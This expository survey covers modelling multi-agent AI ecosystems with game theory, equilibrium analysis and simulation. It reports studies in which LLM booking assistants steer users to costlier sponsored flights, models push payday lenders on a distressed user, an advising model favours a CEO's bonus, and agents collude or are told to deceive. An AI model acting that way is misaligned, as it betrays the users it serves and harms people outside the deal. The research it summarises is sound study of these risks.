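# Modelling ecosystems of interacting AI agents with game theory, mechanism design and simulation

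## What an ecosystem of AI agents is and what a model of one contains

An agent ecosystem is a population of AI agents that act for different people or organisations and whose outcomes depend on one another's actions. An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions over many steps, usually for a person or organisation called its principal. In an LLM agent, a large language model makes the decisions. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, describes the loop in which such an agent works. The model plans a step, the software around it turns the plan into an action such as a search or a purchase, and the result goes back to the model as input for the next step.

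The tools for modelling such populations come largely from economics and biology, where researchers developed them for people, firms and animals. Game theory analyses decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Mechanism design is the reverse problem of finding rules that would bring about a desired outcome. Agent-based simulation runs individual agents step by step on a computer and records what the population does. All three address a problem that tests of single agents miss, which is that a thousand agents can each do exactly what their principals asked and together leave every principal worse off.

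*MPAC* (2026), which proposes a protocol for agents with different principals, lists some everyday cases: relatives' agents negotiating a shared holiday, agents from different legal teams drafting one contract, and smart-home agents of several residents agreeing on a temperature. No agent in these cases has authority over all the others. Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups, and found that by mid-2026 companies often had several agents but rarely connected them by design. The agents could still interact through shared documents, calendars and codebases, and consumers' own agents had started to use companies' customer services. A model therefore has to include what agents share as well as the messages they send each other, because much of the dependence between them arises through shared resources.

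### Ecosystems, teams and societies

An ecosystem of AI agents is more than several agents working on one task. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) proposes four properties that a population of agents needs to count as a society, and illustrates each with a case that lacks it.

One property of an ecosystem is that its agents have individual objectives. A coding system in which one agent plans, another executes the plan and a third reviews the result lacks this property. The agents have different roles, but none has an aim apart from the finished code, so the smallest unit that acts independently is the whole system. Traders who all try to maximise their own profit do have individual objectives, even though their aims are alike, because each could pursue that aim at the expense of the others or of the market.

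The agents also need common rules that set what they may do, what they can see and what happens after a violation. Agents that interact across the open internet through whatever channel is available have no such rules. Autonomy means that the agents make most of the decisions themselves. In the view of Lee and colleagues, algorithmic trading programs lack autonomy because they execute strategies that their firms wrote in advance, so any society they belong to is one of firms. The remaining property, scale with complexity, requires a large population in sustained contact, which rules out two or three agents negotiating a price. Chatbots with billions of users do not qualify either, because the agents form no lasting relations and do not influence one another over time.

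Lee and colleagues conclude that no existing system has all four properties in full. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, has enough agents, but its public posts do not show how much users steer their agents or what objectives the agents pursue.

That bar is higher than modelling requires. Individual objectives are essential, because without them there is a single player, and coordinating its parts is an engineering problem. The other properties are matters of degree and mostly affect which kind of model fits. Trading programs with fixed rules, for example, affect each other's profits whether or not they count as autonomous. Common rules can also be minimal or absent. Reid and colleagues sort deployments by how much governance the agents share: one organisation may govern every agent, several organisations may accept a common framework, or agents may meet in open environments with no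 central authority. Lee and colleagues would not call an open environment without rules a society, but it can hold an ecosystem, and it is where a single organisation has the least control over what happens.

### A shared service as a game

These populations are hard to analyse because each agent's best action depends on what the others do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* contrasts kicking a rock down a hill with kicking a person down it. The rock's weight and the slope determine what happens to the rock, but the person may see the kick coming, dodge it or kick back, so the kicker must also consider what the person expects.

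A game is a formal description of a situation of this second sort. It lists the players, the actions open to each, what each knows when it acts, and the payoffs. A payoff is a number the modeller assigns to show how good an outcome is for a player under the objective the model gives that player. The modeller may assign it wrongly, and assigning it doesn't imply that the player has feelings or desires. A strategy is a rule that specifies what a player does in every situation it may meet, such as "hold back unless most of the others took too much last time". Holding back on one occasion is only an action.

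*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple case. Many AI assistants, each with a different user, call the same rate-limited online service, which slows down for everyone when requests exceed a certain volume. Each assistant can use the service heavily for its own user or hold back. The assistants do not know one another and have no way to agree on norms, and they make decisions too fast for users to approve each one.

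The simplest of the games that Willis and colleagues use to study such dilemmas is the public goods game. Suppose *n* agents share the service and *m* of them show restraint. Each agent, restrained or not, receives

2*m*/*n*, plus 1 if it does not restrain itself.

The 1 is the extra service an unrestrained agent takes for its user. An agent that restrains itself gives this up, but the capacity it leaves free is worth twice as much to the group, whose members share the benefit equally. With four agents, the payoffs are as follows.

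| Restrained agents (*m*) | Payoff to each restrained agent | Payoff to each unrestrained agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | – | 8 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 7 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| 0 | – | 1 | 4 |

If all four agents restrain themselves, each gets 2 × 4/4 = 2. If none do, each gets 1. If only three do, each of them gets 2 × 3/4 = 1.5, and the fourth gets 1.5 + 1 = 2.5. The total is always *n* + *m*, so each agent that restrains itself adds 1 to the group's total, but it would earn more for its own principal if it didn't.

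The game assumes that every restrained agent adds the same benefit. A real rate limit may work more like a threshold, and Willis and colleagues also study a game in which everyone receives 2 if at least half the agents show restraint and nothing otherwise. As before, each unrestrained agent receives 1 extra. With four agents, the best total is then 10, reached when two are restrained and two are not, because a third agent that showed restraint would lose 1 and help nobody. A modeller who chooses between the two games is therefore making an assumption about how the service works, and that assumption changes which outcome is best.

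Similar cases have occurred, though there is little evidence about agents in particular. Willis and colleagues cite automated programs that downloaded training data so aggressively that small code-hosting sites went offline. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 surges in demand for government services, across 11 jurisdictions, that officials or reputable secondary sources attributed to AI use. Some German social courts, for example, attributed a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025 largely to AI-generated claims. As in the example above, requests become easier to make while capacity stays limited. But in almost all the cases, people used a language model only to write the text and handled the rest of the process themselves, and Schmitz and colleagues state that their method cannot show how much of any surge AI caused.

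### What a model has to specify

The payoff formula is only one part of a model. To say anything about what a population does over time, a modeller has to settle six things. Willis and colleagues settle them as follows when they study how users copy one another:

- Who is present: 512 users, each with an assistant that combines one of three language models with an instruction to favour either the user or the group.
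- What each wants: the payoffs in the formula above, added up over the rounds of play.
- What each can see and do: an assistant either restrains itself or does not, and after each round it learns how many agents showed restraint but not which ones.
- Who meets whom: the simulation draws random groups, of 4 agents in one experiment and 64 in another, and each group plays 20 rounds.
- How strategies change: from time to time a user compares results with a randomly chosen peer, and the better the peer has done, the more likely the user is to copy the peer's model and instruction.
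- What the rules are: the payoff formula stays fixed, and agents can neither send messages nor pay or fine one another.

Any of these entries can be disputed, and a different choice can change the model's result. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, point out that models of mixed populations of humans and AI typically treat artificial agents as independent, although one company may own many of them and coordinate what they do. If one company runs three of the four assistants in the four-agent example, each act of restraint takes 1 from the company's total payoff but returns 0.5 to each of its three assistants, or 1.5 in all. The company now gains from restraint, although the payoff formula is the same and only the players have changed. Han and colleagues add that current models also poorly capture the wide differences in agents' abilities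 and the way laws and norms change along with the agents.

How much detail a model needs depends on its purpose. If the provider of the shared service wants to predict how slow it will be next month with another thousand assistants, the model needs measured request volumes and a realistic account of the rate limit, and the test is whether the forecast comes true. Explaining a mechanism takes far less detail. The table above shows, without any data, how assistants that each do well by their users can make the service worse for everyone, though only observation can establish whether this is what slows down a particular service. When the purpose is to design a new rule, such as a charge for heavy use, the provider has to know how agents would respond to it before it exists, and their past behaviour under the old rule may be a poor guide.

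A model built for one purpose can easily mislead when used for another. Willis and colleagues guard against this by describing their analysis of copying as structural rather than predictive. They use it to identify the mixtures of assistants towards which the population drifts, not to predict how quickly any real deployment would get there.

### Kinds of failure, and where an ecosystem ends

The shared service is an example of only one kind of failure. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) classifies failures by how far the agents' objectives agree and by whether cooperation among them is desirable.

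Miscoordination occurs when agents share an objective but choose incompatible actions. Hammond and colleagues trained one language model to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, as in the United States, and another to pull over to the left, following an Indian convention. Together the two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. The experiment shows that agents with a common goal can still fail to coordinate, but it is weak evidence of how often they would fail on real roads, because opposed training makes such failures close to inevitable.

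Hammond and colleagues define conflict broadly as any outcome among agents with partly different objectives that could be better for someone without being worse for anyone else. They give the example of an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. The shared service is also in conflict when none of its four agents shows restraint, because each gets 1 when they could all get 2. If only one agent is unrestrained, the outcome is not a conflict, even if it looks unfair, because any change that helps one of the others would make some agent worse off.

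Collusion is undesirable cooperation. Assistants that limit their use of a common service benefit everyone who relies on it, but when competing sellers avoid undercutting each other, their customers pay higher prices. The agents' payoffs alone cannot distinguish these cases, so a model meant to detect collusion has to include the people outside the arrangement whom it harms. Hammond and colleagues also list seven risk factors, including private information and selection pressures, that can lead to these failures largely regardless of the agents' precise incentives.

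Who else belongs in the model depends on how separate the ecosystem is from the rest of the economy. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) describes economies of AI agents along two axes. The first is whether the economy is intentional, meaning someone builds it for a purpose such as safe experimentation, or emergent, meaning it arises as a by-product of people adopting agents. The second is how permeable its boundary is, meaning how much events inside and outside affect each other. In one of the paper's scenarios, two assistants try to book the same holiday accommodation for the same date. The one that gives way receives payment from the other in a currency that only agents use, and can spend it later on a request its user cares about more. Introducing such a currency would be a deliberate attempt to make the boundary less permeable.

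Tomašev and colleagues expect that without deliberate intervention the agent economy will be emergent and probably permeable, which in the extreme case means that agents take part in the existing human economy. No single actor controls how permeable the boundary is. A permeable economy is harder to model than a sealed test market because the list of participants is incomplete and includes people and firms, who adapt to the agents around them. Han and colleagues cite an experiment in which a small fraction of bots that behaved randomly significantly improved coordination among humans on a network. A model that left out the human responses would have missed this effect.

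## What it means for an AI agent to respond to incentives

A payoff table predicts behaviour only if the agents act on the payoffs in it. It is hard to judge whether AI agents do, partly because people use the word "incentive" to mean at least four things.

### Four things called an incentive

The principal's interest is what the principal stands to gain or lose. The stated objective is the goal given to the agent in its prompt. The training reward is a score, such as a rating of the model's answers, that the developer used to adjust the model before release. It shaped the model's habits, but a deployed agent no longer receives it and is not necessarily trying to get it. Commercial pressure acts on the whole population of agents, because companies keep the agents that earn or save them money and drop the rest.

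The incentives surrounding an AI agent can conflict. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated an experiment in which a language model is the booking assistant for a travel site that has sponsorship deals with three airlines. A user wants to fly to Mumbai, and the model can see two flights with similar schedules, a sponsored one for $1,200–1,500 and an unsponsored one for $500–700. The cheaper flight is better for the user, but the site's standing instructions to the model, called a system prompt, mildly favour the sponsors. Training may have rewarded the model both for following a company's instructions and for helping users, which conflict here. The site also has a reason to keep whichever assistant brings in the most sponsorship money, at least until travellers notice and leave.

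Ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, recommended the more expensive flight in 46.9% of trials on average, with individual models ranging from 17% to 81%. When a blunter prompt told the same models to promote the sponsors, in this case payday lenders, they did so to a user in financial distress in 95.8% of trials. Most of these models are small, but a newer model, GPT-5.6-Sol-low, also acted against its user's interest, without being told to promote sponsors. In the simulated shop of *CAVEAT* (2026), sponsored products near the top of the search results cut the share of purchases in which it chose the best product for its user from 100% to 63.3%.

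A modeller who treats the traveller's savings as the assistant's payoff will predict the cheap flight and be wrong in almost half the trials. Treating the sponsorship money as the payoff gives the opposite prediction, which is wrong slightly more often.

Even the principal's interest can be ambiguous. In one trial from *Loyalty Capture* (2026), a model advised a company on whether to end a research programme. Ending it would lift operating income just past the target for the chief executive's bonus. In its reasoning, the model noted the bonus, then favoured ending the programme for the sake of near-term returns. The training reward and commercial pressure can also both work against the user's interests. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) argues that this happens when developers optimise assistants for engagement, since such an assistant may endorse a judgement that it should question.

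### What the payoff-maximiser assumption implies

Treating an agent as a payoff maximiser means assuming that it picks the action with the highest expected payoff. The agent need not be selfish, since its payoff can include benefits to others. It also need not calculate expected payoffs, as long as it makes the same choices as an agent that does. But the assumption has three consequences that researchers can test in experiments.

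- **Preferences are consistent.** An agent that prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C, and the order in which the options appear must not matter.
- **Behaviour changes when relative payoffs change enough.** In the four-agent shared service, where restraint costs an agent 1 and returns it 0.5, a maximiser doesn't restrain itself. If the extra service were worth only 0.25, restraint would leave the agent 0.25 better off, and a maximiser would switch.
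- **Behaviour stays the same when all payoffs grow or shrink together.** With every payoff 100 times larger, restraint would cost the agent 50 on balance instead of 0.5, and it would still be the worse choice.

The last rule holds for payoffs but not always for money, because a second million may be worth less to someone than the first.

### Tests on LLM agents

How consistent LLM agents are depends on the kind of choice. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios. When one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk, every model preferred it. Scores for transitivity, the A-B-C rule above, ranged from 0.86 to 1, where 1 is perfect. But adding a clearly worse third portfolio often changed how strongly a model preferred one of the original two to the other. Models were less consistent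 in moral choices. In *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), only 36 of 60 sets of choices by five models fitted a single ranking, even under the test that the models passed most often.

*When Identity Overrides Incentives* (Manoranjan and Gaikwad, 2026) examines what happens when payoffs compete with an assigned role. Four agents play an industrialist, a government, an environmental activist and a citizen. Each chooses once between two actions, such as polluting or producing cleanly, without seeing what the others choose. The payoffs support joint environmental action in 41 of the 53 scenarios, and pollution, no regulation, no campaign and cheap goods in the other 12. The supported outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no agent could gain by changing only its own action.

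The experiment varied whether agents saw the full payoff table and whether they received a persona, a short description of their role's identity and motives. It used four open models (Qwen2.5 with 7 and 32 billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B) and ran each scenario five times per condition. In the 12 pollution scenarios, agents with personas almost never reached an equilibrium, even when they could see the payoffs. With the payoff table and no personas, the larger Qwen model reached an equilibrium in 90% of runs and the smaller in 65%. Llama and Mistral did not reach an equilibrium in any condition.

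This is good evidence that a persona can outweigh a payoff table, but it doesn't show that every agent ignored its payoffs. An outcome is an equilibrium only if all four agents choose the actions that make it up, so one activist who campaigns in character is enough to prevent it. A persona that describes motives is also a stated objective, so these agents had two to choose between.

It is also unclear whether the Qwen models followed payoffs once the personas were removed. In the 41 environmental scenarios, showing the payoff table to agents without personas cut the larger model's equilibrium rate from 96.1% to 16.6%. The rate should not have fallen so far if the agents were using the table well.

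Newer models do respond to payoffs when no persona competes with those payoffs. In *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026), six models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, played a game in which one player wins by matching the other's choice and the other wins by mismatching. Foster raised the first player's prize for matching on one action to eight times the base amount. Models that reasoned before answering then chose that action in 95% to 99.7% of replies, close to the 96% of human subjects who did so in an earlier experiment. An agent would do this if it cared about its own prize and assumed its opponent was equally likely to choose either action. Equilibrium analysis instead predicts an even split, because an opponent can exploit a predictable player.

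Promising a reward for good work differs from changing the payoffs of listed actions. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as policies or lives saved in different countries. A ranking fitted to some of each model's choices predicted 94.4% of the rest. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and other texts for a competition whose sponsor would fund either an outcome the model had ranked high or one it had ranked low. Blinded judges preferred the text written for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Texts written after a plain appeal for effort won 76.8% of their comparisons. A modeller therefore cannot assume that preferences measured in a questionnaire will act as payoffs elsewhere.

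*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) likewise found no detectable effect of incentive wording on task success in 240 runs with two models. Su argues that something counts as an incentive only if it enters the agent's decision, for example by changing the agent's computing budget or the tools available to it.

### Multiplying every payoff

The scaling rule can be tested unusually cleanly, because theory predicts that scaling has exactly zero effect. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) uses a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In any single round of this game, each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The prompt describes a criminal interrogation with penalties of 0, 2, 6 or 10, and instructs the agent to keep its total penalty low over ten rounds. The experiment multiplied these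 penalties by ten factors from 0.01 to 1,000.

Five commercial models each played against a copy of themselves in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic. Each agent's prompt also described it as either cooperative or selfish. The full design had 10,000 games and 200,000 decisions. The table gives each model's lowest and highest cooperation rate across the ten scales.

| Model | Lowest | Highest |
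|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.1% | 45.2% |
| Qwen3 235B-A22B | 39.9% | 49.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.2% | 87.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8% | 68.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4% | 91.0% |

Some spread would arise by chance, but spreads this large almost never appeared when Han and colleagues shuffled the scale labels at random. The models also moved in different directions. Grok mostly defected when the penalties were tiny and mostly cooperated at ordinary sizes, while Qwen became slightly less cooperative as the penalties grew. Averaging the five models hides much of this, since the pooled rate varies by only 15 points.

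Within every model, the spread across scales was also about twice as large in some languages as in others. But the prompts differed in more than translation, because the Chinese and Arabic versions asked agents to maximise a reward while listing penalties. Unexpectedly, at the smallest scales, where no penalty exceeded 1, all five models cooperated more when given a selfish persona than when given a cooperative one. Qwen and Grok did so at every scale. The experiment does not establish why. In an interrogation, a model might take "cooperative" to mean helpful to the police, but that alone wouldn't explain why Claude and Gemini reversed at larger scales.

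The largest departures from the rule occurred at small scales. Han and colleagues suggest several possible causes. For example, models may represent fractions differently from whole numbers, and the story and persona stay the same while the penalties shrink. Foster's results fit this pattern. In the matching game, raising the base prize from $10 to $100 or from $100 to $1,000 changed no model's average choice by more than 4.4 percentage points. The games and models differ, so the comparison is only suggestive, but modellers have more reason to worry about payoffs of 0.02 than payoffs of 2,000.

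### Whether game theory still applies

These findings support an argument that game theory does not apply to LLM agents. The agents' behaviour depends on personas, units and languages, which a game's formal description does not include, so two deployments of the same formal game can have different outcomes. Correcting the payoffs won't help, because they were already correct. Manoranjan and Gaikwad similarly think that payoff maximisation within a fixed game may be the wrong model for simulations of policy disputes.

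The argument is a good objection to copying payoffs from a prompt and expecting agents to maximise them, but a weaker one to using payoffs to describe what is at stake. If none of the four assistants holds back, the shared service slows down for all their users, whatever made the assistants behave that way. Predicting behaviour takes more than payoffs, and there are three main proposals for what to add.

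**Quantal response** keeps the payoffs but lets agents make mistakes, with costly mistakes rarer than cheap ones. The probability of choosing action *a* is

P(*a*) = exp(λ*U*(*a*)) / Σ exp(λ*U*(*b*)),

where *U*(*a*) is the expected payoff of *a* and the sum runs over every available action *b*. The number λ measures how sharply choices respond to payoffs. At λ = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as λ grows it approaches a perfect maximiser. Since each agent's expected payoffs usually depend on what the others do, a quantal response equilibrium is a set of probabilities that satisfies the formula for all agents at once.

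If the modeller rescales the four-agent service's payoffs to run from 0 to 1, restraint pays 0.25 less than the alternative, and an agent chooses it with probability 1/(1 + exp(0.25λ)). *Test-Time Compute Games* (2026) cites estimates that put λ for people between 4 and 16 on this scale. An agent in that range would choose restraint 27% of the time at λ = 4 and 2% of the time at λ = 16.

Buchanan and Foster point out that a language model picks its next token, a word or piece of a word, by the same formula, with its internal scores in place of payoffs and a setting called temperature in place of 1/λ. In *Decision Aggregation under Quantal Response* (2026), raising the temperature from 0.5 to 1 lowered the fitted λ from 13.25 to 8.93. But the formula guarantees only the form of the noise in a single token. For quantal response to describe the model's choices, the scores must also rise with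 the payoffs, and a λ fitted in one setting must hold in another.

Both conditions are doubtful. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, studied seven language models in a bluffing game. Each model's usual rate of bluffing alone predicted its new choices at least as well as any quantal response or equilibrium model they tried. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found that inconsistent choices were rarely just noise around one ranking. Scale is also a problem, because multiplying all payoffs by ten has the same effect in the formula as multiplying λ by ten. Higher stakes should therefore produce more defection in a one-off dilemma. Grok defected less at higher stakes, although its game had ten rounds, which can give players some reason to cooperate.

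*Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Zhao, Jain and Subramanian, 2026) presents a more flexible model that lets agents' choices depend on one another. Overall, it fitted play between GPT-5.x models more closely than the standard formula did. But in a game with two players and two actions each, the model has four adjustable parameters, and three are enough to describe the frequencies of all the outcomes. A close fit in such a game is therefore weak evidence that the model would predict play in a new one.

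**Treating the principal as the player** means assuming that the maximiser is the person or company that configures the agent, not the agent itself. In *Reasoning and Behavioral Equilibria in LLM-Nash Games* (2025), a player's strategy is the prompt it writes, and in equilibrium no player could do better by changing only its own prompt. A persona that outweighs a payoff table is then one of the principal's options. The choice of prompt can matter a great deal. On the travel site, Maier and colleagues saw sponsored recommendations from the ten open-weight models fall from 46.9% to 1.0% when users first asked for a neutral comparison table. A principal who can retrain the model has even more control. Buchanan and Foster trained one open model to preset levels of risk tolerance, and its choices matched them closely.

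For this to work, principals have to know what they want, see the results and learn which instructions produce which behaviour. A traveller who doesn't know about the sponsors has no reason to ask for a table. A principal who tells Qwen to be selfish may get more cooperation than one who tells it to be cooperative, and would only find this out by testing. The modeller also has to identify the right principal. *Who Is Really Playing?* (2026), for example, treats the LLMs that advise many users as the players, because a single LLM can coordinate what its users do.

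**Selection** could make a population behave as if it maximised payoffs, even if no agent or principal did, if people keep copying the agents that do best. The copies have to behave like the originals, and copying has to continue long enough to have this effect before new AI models or conditions replace the old ones. People must also judge success by the same payoff that the game-theoretic model uses. On the travel site, the company chooses the assistant and sees the sponsorship income, so selection would favour assistants that raise this income even when travellers pay twice as much for their flights.

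## Equilibrium, and games estimated from simulation

If principals or selection keep pushing a population of agents towards higher payoffs, the population may reach a state in which nobody gains from a further change. Equilibrium analysis looks for such states without modelling how the population gets there. Whether agents reach one depends on how they learn.

### Nash equilibrium in the shared service

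To state formally that no single player gains by changing only its own strategy, write *s*ᵢ for the strategy of player *i*, *s*₋ᵢ for the strategies of everyone else, and *u*ᵢ for player *i*'s payoff. The strategies form a Nash equilibrium if

*u*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ, *s*₋ᵢ) ≥ *u*ᵢ(*t*, *s*₋ᵢ)

for every player *i* and every strategy *t* that player *i* could use instead. A strategy may also be mixed, which means that the player chooses at random with fixed probabilities. The payoffs in the formula are then averages.

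In the shared service with *n* agents, suppose that *k* of the other agents restrain themselves. An agent that joins them receives 2(*k* + 1)/*n*, and an agent that doesn't receives 2*k*/*n* + 1. Restraint therefore changes the agent's payoff by 2/*n* − 1. With more than two agents this is negative whatever the others do, so the only equilibrium is for no agent to restrain itself. In a group of 64, an agent that gives up 1 gets back about 0.03. With two agents, restraint doesn't change an agent's payoff, so every outcome is an equilibrium.

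The regret of an outcome is the most that any player could gain by switching. An outcome is an ε-Nash equilibrium if its regret is at most ε. If all four agents restrain themselves, any one of them could raise its payoff from 2 to 2.5, so the regret is 0.5 and the outcome is a 0.5-Nash equilibrium. Modellers need this looser concept because measured payoffs are never exact, and because a principal may not bother to reconfigure an agent for a tiny gain.

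### When there are several equilibria

The shared service has a single equilibrium, but many games have more than one. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, use the example of two people who want to go to a concert together, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. Suppose each person's agent has to buy a ticket without contacting the other agent. The first number in each cell is the Bach lover's payoff and the second is the Stravinsky lover's.

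| | Second agent buys Bach | Second agent buys Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| First agent buys Bach | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| First agent buys Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

It is an equilibrium for both agents to buy Bach tickets, and another for both to buy Stravinsky tickets. In a third equilibrium, each agent buys its own principal's favourite with probability 60%. The two principals attend the same concert only 48% of the time, and each gets an average payoff of 1.2, which is less than either gets in the other two equilibria.

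Predicting only that the agents will reach an equilibrium rules out none of the four cells, since all of them can occur in the third equilibrium. Something outside the payoff table, such as a convention or what happened last time, has to determine which equilibrium they reach.

Game theorists have proposed refinements, which are extra conditions that rule out implausible equilibria. *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman, 2026) uses a refinement that requires a player's strategy to be the best available at every point where the player might have to decide, given what the player believes has happened so far. This excludes equilibria that depend on a threat the player would not carry out. It does not help with the concert example, where neither agent makes a threat.

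A shared signal does help. If both agents see the same coin toss and buy Bach on heads and Stravinsky on tails, each principal gets 2.5 on average, and neither agent gains by ignoring the coin. This is a correlated equilibrium. Formally, a signal draws a combination of strategies with probability *p* and tells each player only its own part. The distribution *p* is a correlated equilibrium if

Σ *p*(*s*ᵢ, *s*₋ᵢ) [*u*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ, *s*₋ᵢ) − *u*ᵢ(*t*, *s*₋ᵢ)] ≥ 0

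for every player *i*, every recommendation *s*ᵢ and every alternative *t*, where the sum runs over everything the others might do. In words, a player that hears its recommendation, and expects the others to follow theirs, has no reason to disobey. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the recommendations are independent of one another.

The threshold version of the shared service has seven equilibria in which no agent randomises. In one, nobody holds back. In the other six, one for each possible pair, exactly two of the four agents do. The provider could pick two agents at random and ask them to hold back. Each gets 2 by complying but would get 1 by refusing, because only one agent would then be holding back. The other two agents get 3 and would get 2 if they held back as well. Every agent averages 2.5, so a simple rota would solve the problem. In the original version no signal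 can do this, because an agent asked to hold back always earns more by refusing.

### How hard an equilibrium is to find

John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if players may randomise. His proof doesn't give a fast way to find one. In 2006 Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou showed that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete, and Chen and Deng showed the same for games with only two players.

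PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution. Each problem is like a huge network of one-way paths that never branch or merge. A path from a known starting point must end somewhere, and its end is a solution, but the number of steps to reach it can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Finding an equilibrium is "complete" for this class, which means that a method that quickly found one in every game would also quickly solve every other problem in the class. Most complexity theorists doubt that such a method exists.

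This result concerns the hardest games, and others are easier to solve. The shared-service example took one line of algebra, and fast exact methods exist for two-player zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Correlated equilibria are also easy to compute from a complete payoff table. Konicki and colleagues (2026) prove that their algorithm converges to the right answer in two-player zero-sum games. For other two-player games they rely on experiments, in which it did well.

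The difficulty of computing an equilibrium affects how well it predicts agents' behaviour, as well as how long the computation takes. If a computer that holds the entire payoff table cannot find an equilibrium in a reasonable time, there is little reason to expect a population of agents, each with a partial view of the game, to find one.

### Agents that can read each other's code

Some equilibria exist only when players can inspect one another. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, suppose both players get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium. Now suppose each principal instead submits a program that reads the other program before acting, and both submit "cooperate if the other program is identical to this one, otherwise defect". Both programs cooperate and earn 3. If one principal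 switches to a program with different code, the other's program defects and the principal that switched earns at most 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, which Tennenholtz (2004) called a program equilibrium. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, so transparency makes good outcomes possible but does not guarantee them.

*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested whether language models can play such games. Models were given the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with all informative names scrambled. The best model, o4-mini, predicted with 84% accuracy whether a strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. Agents based on the model Kimi K2 then wrote programs for two repeated games, and could study the opponent's last program before each rewrite. Each agent was told to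 be cooperative, to be deceptive or simply to maximise its payoff. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the results to calculate how the mix of these types would change if the more successful ones became more common. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the population could become all cooperative or all deceptive. In a game about collecting coins, the agents told simply to maximise their payoff took over.

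These results don't isolate the effect of reading code. In a ten-round game, players can also respond to each other's past moves, and the programs analysed the opponent's code less and less after the first rewrite. The experiments assume complete transparency, which competing firms have reason to refuse.

### Building a game from simulations

Every payoff so far came from a formula. For most agent ecosystems nobody has one, because the outcome depends on long exchanges between complicated programs. Empirical game-theoretic analysis gets the payoffs from simulation instead. The procedure that Wellman and colleagues describe runs as follows:

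1. Choose a few candidate strategies for each player, such as several bidding programs or several ways to prompt a model.
2. Simulate the combinations of candidates, many times each.
3. Enter each player's average payoff in a table.
4. Find an equilibrium of the table.
5. Search outside the table for a strategy that would earn more against that equilibrium.
6. Add this strategy to the candidates and repeat, until the search finds no worthwhile gain.

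This suits LLM agents because the simulation records whatever they do, and only the principals choosing among the candidates have to respond to payoffs.

An auction example from the survey illustrates the steps. Three bidders compete in three auctions in a row, and the highest bidder in each pays what it bid. The candidate strategies are to bid 30%, 50% or 70% of what the item would add to the value of the bidder's winnings so far. The survey's simulations ran each combination 10,000 times. When all three bid 30%, each earns 51.5 on average. A bidder that switches alone to 50% earns 44.2, and one that switches alone to 70% earns 28.9, so bidding 30% is an equilibrium of the table. It remains an equilibrium when a 40% candidate is added, because a bidder that switches to 40% would earn only 50.5. With five bidders, it is no longer an equilibrium, because switching alone from 30% to 50% raises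 a bidder's earnings from 37.6 to 39.2.

In this example, people chose the candidate strategies. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), a method from 2017, automates step 5. It uses reinforcement learning to train a new strategy by trial and error against opponents drawn from a mixture of the existing candidates, then adds it to the table.

Training a new strategy against the current equilibrium can make it so specialised that it does poorly against everything else. Wang and Wellman (2023), in *Regularization for Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, stop the equilibrium calculation early and train against the rough answer. In a small poker game, this reached low regret faster than training against the exact equilibrium. They explain that the rough answers were usually closer to an equilibrium of the full game, even though they were further from an equilibrium of the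 payoff table.

### The size of the table

If each of *n* players has *k* candidate strategies, there are *kⁿ* combinations to simulate. If the players are interchangeable, only the number using each strategy matters, so the number of combinations falls sharply, to (*n* + *k* − 1)! / (*n*! (*k* − 1)!).

| Players | Strategies each | All combinations | If players are interchangeable |
|---|---|---|---|
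| 3 | 3 | 27 | 10 |
| 6 | 3 | 729 | 28 |
| 20 | 5 | about 95 trillion | 10,626 |
| 20 | 10 | 100 quintillion | about 10 million |

Agents with different principals are rarely interchangeable. At best, the modeller can sort them into groups, such as buyers and sellers, and treat the agents in each group alike.

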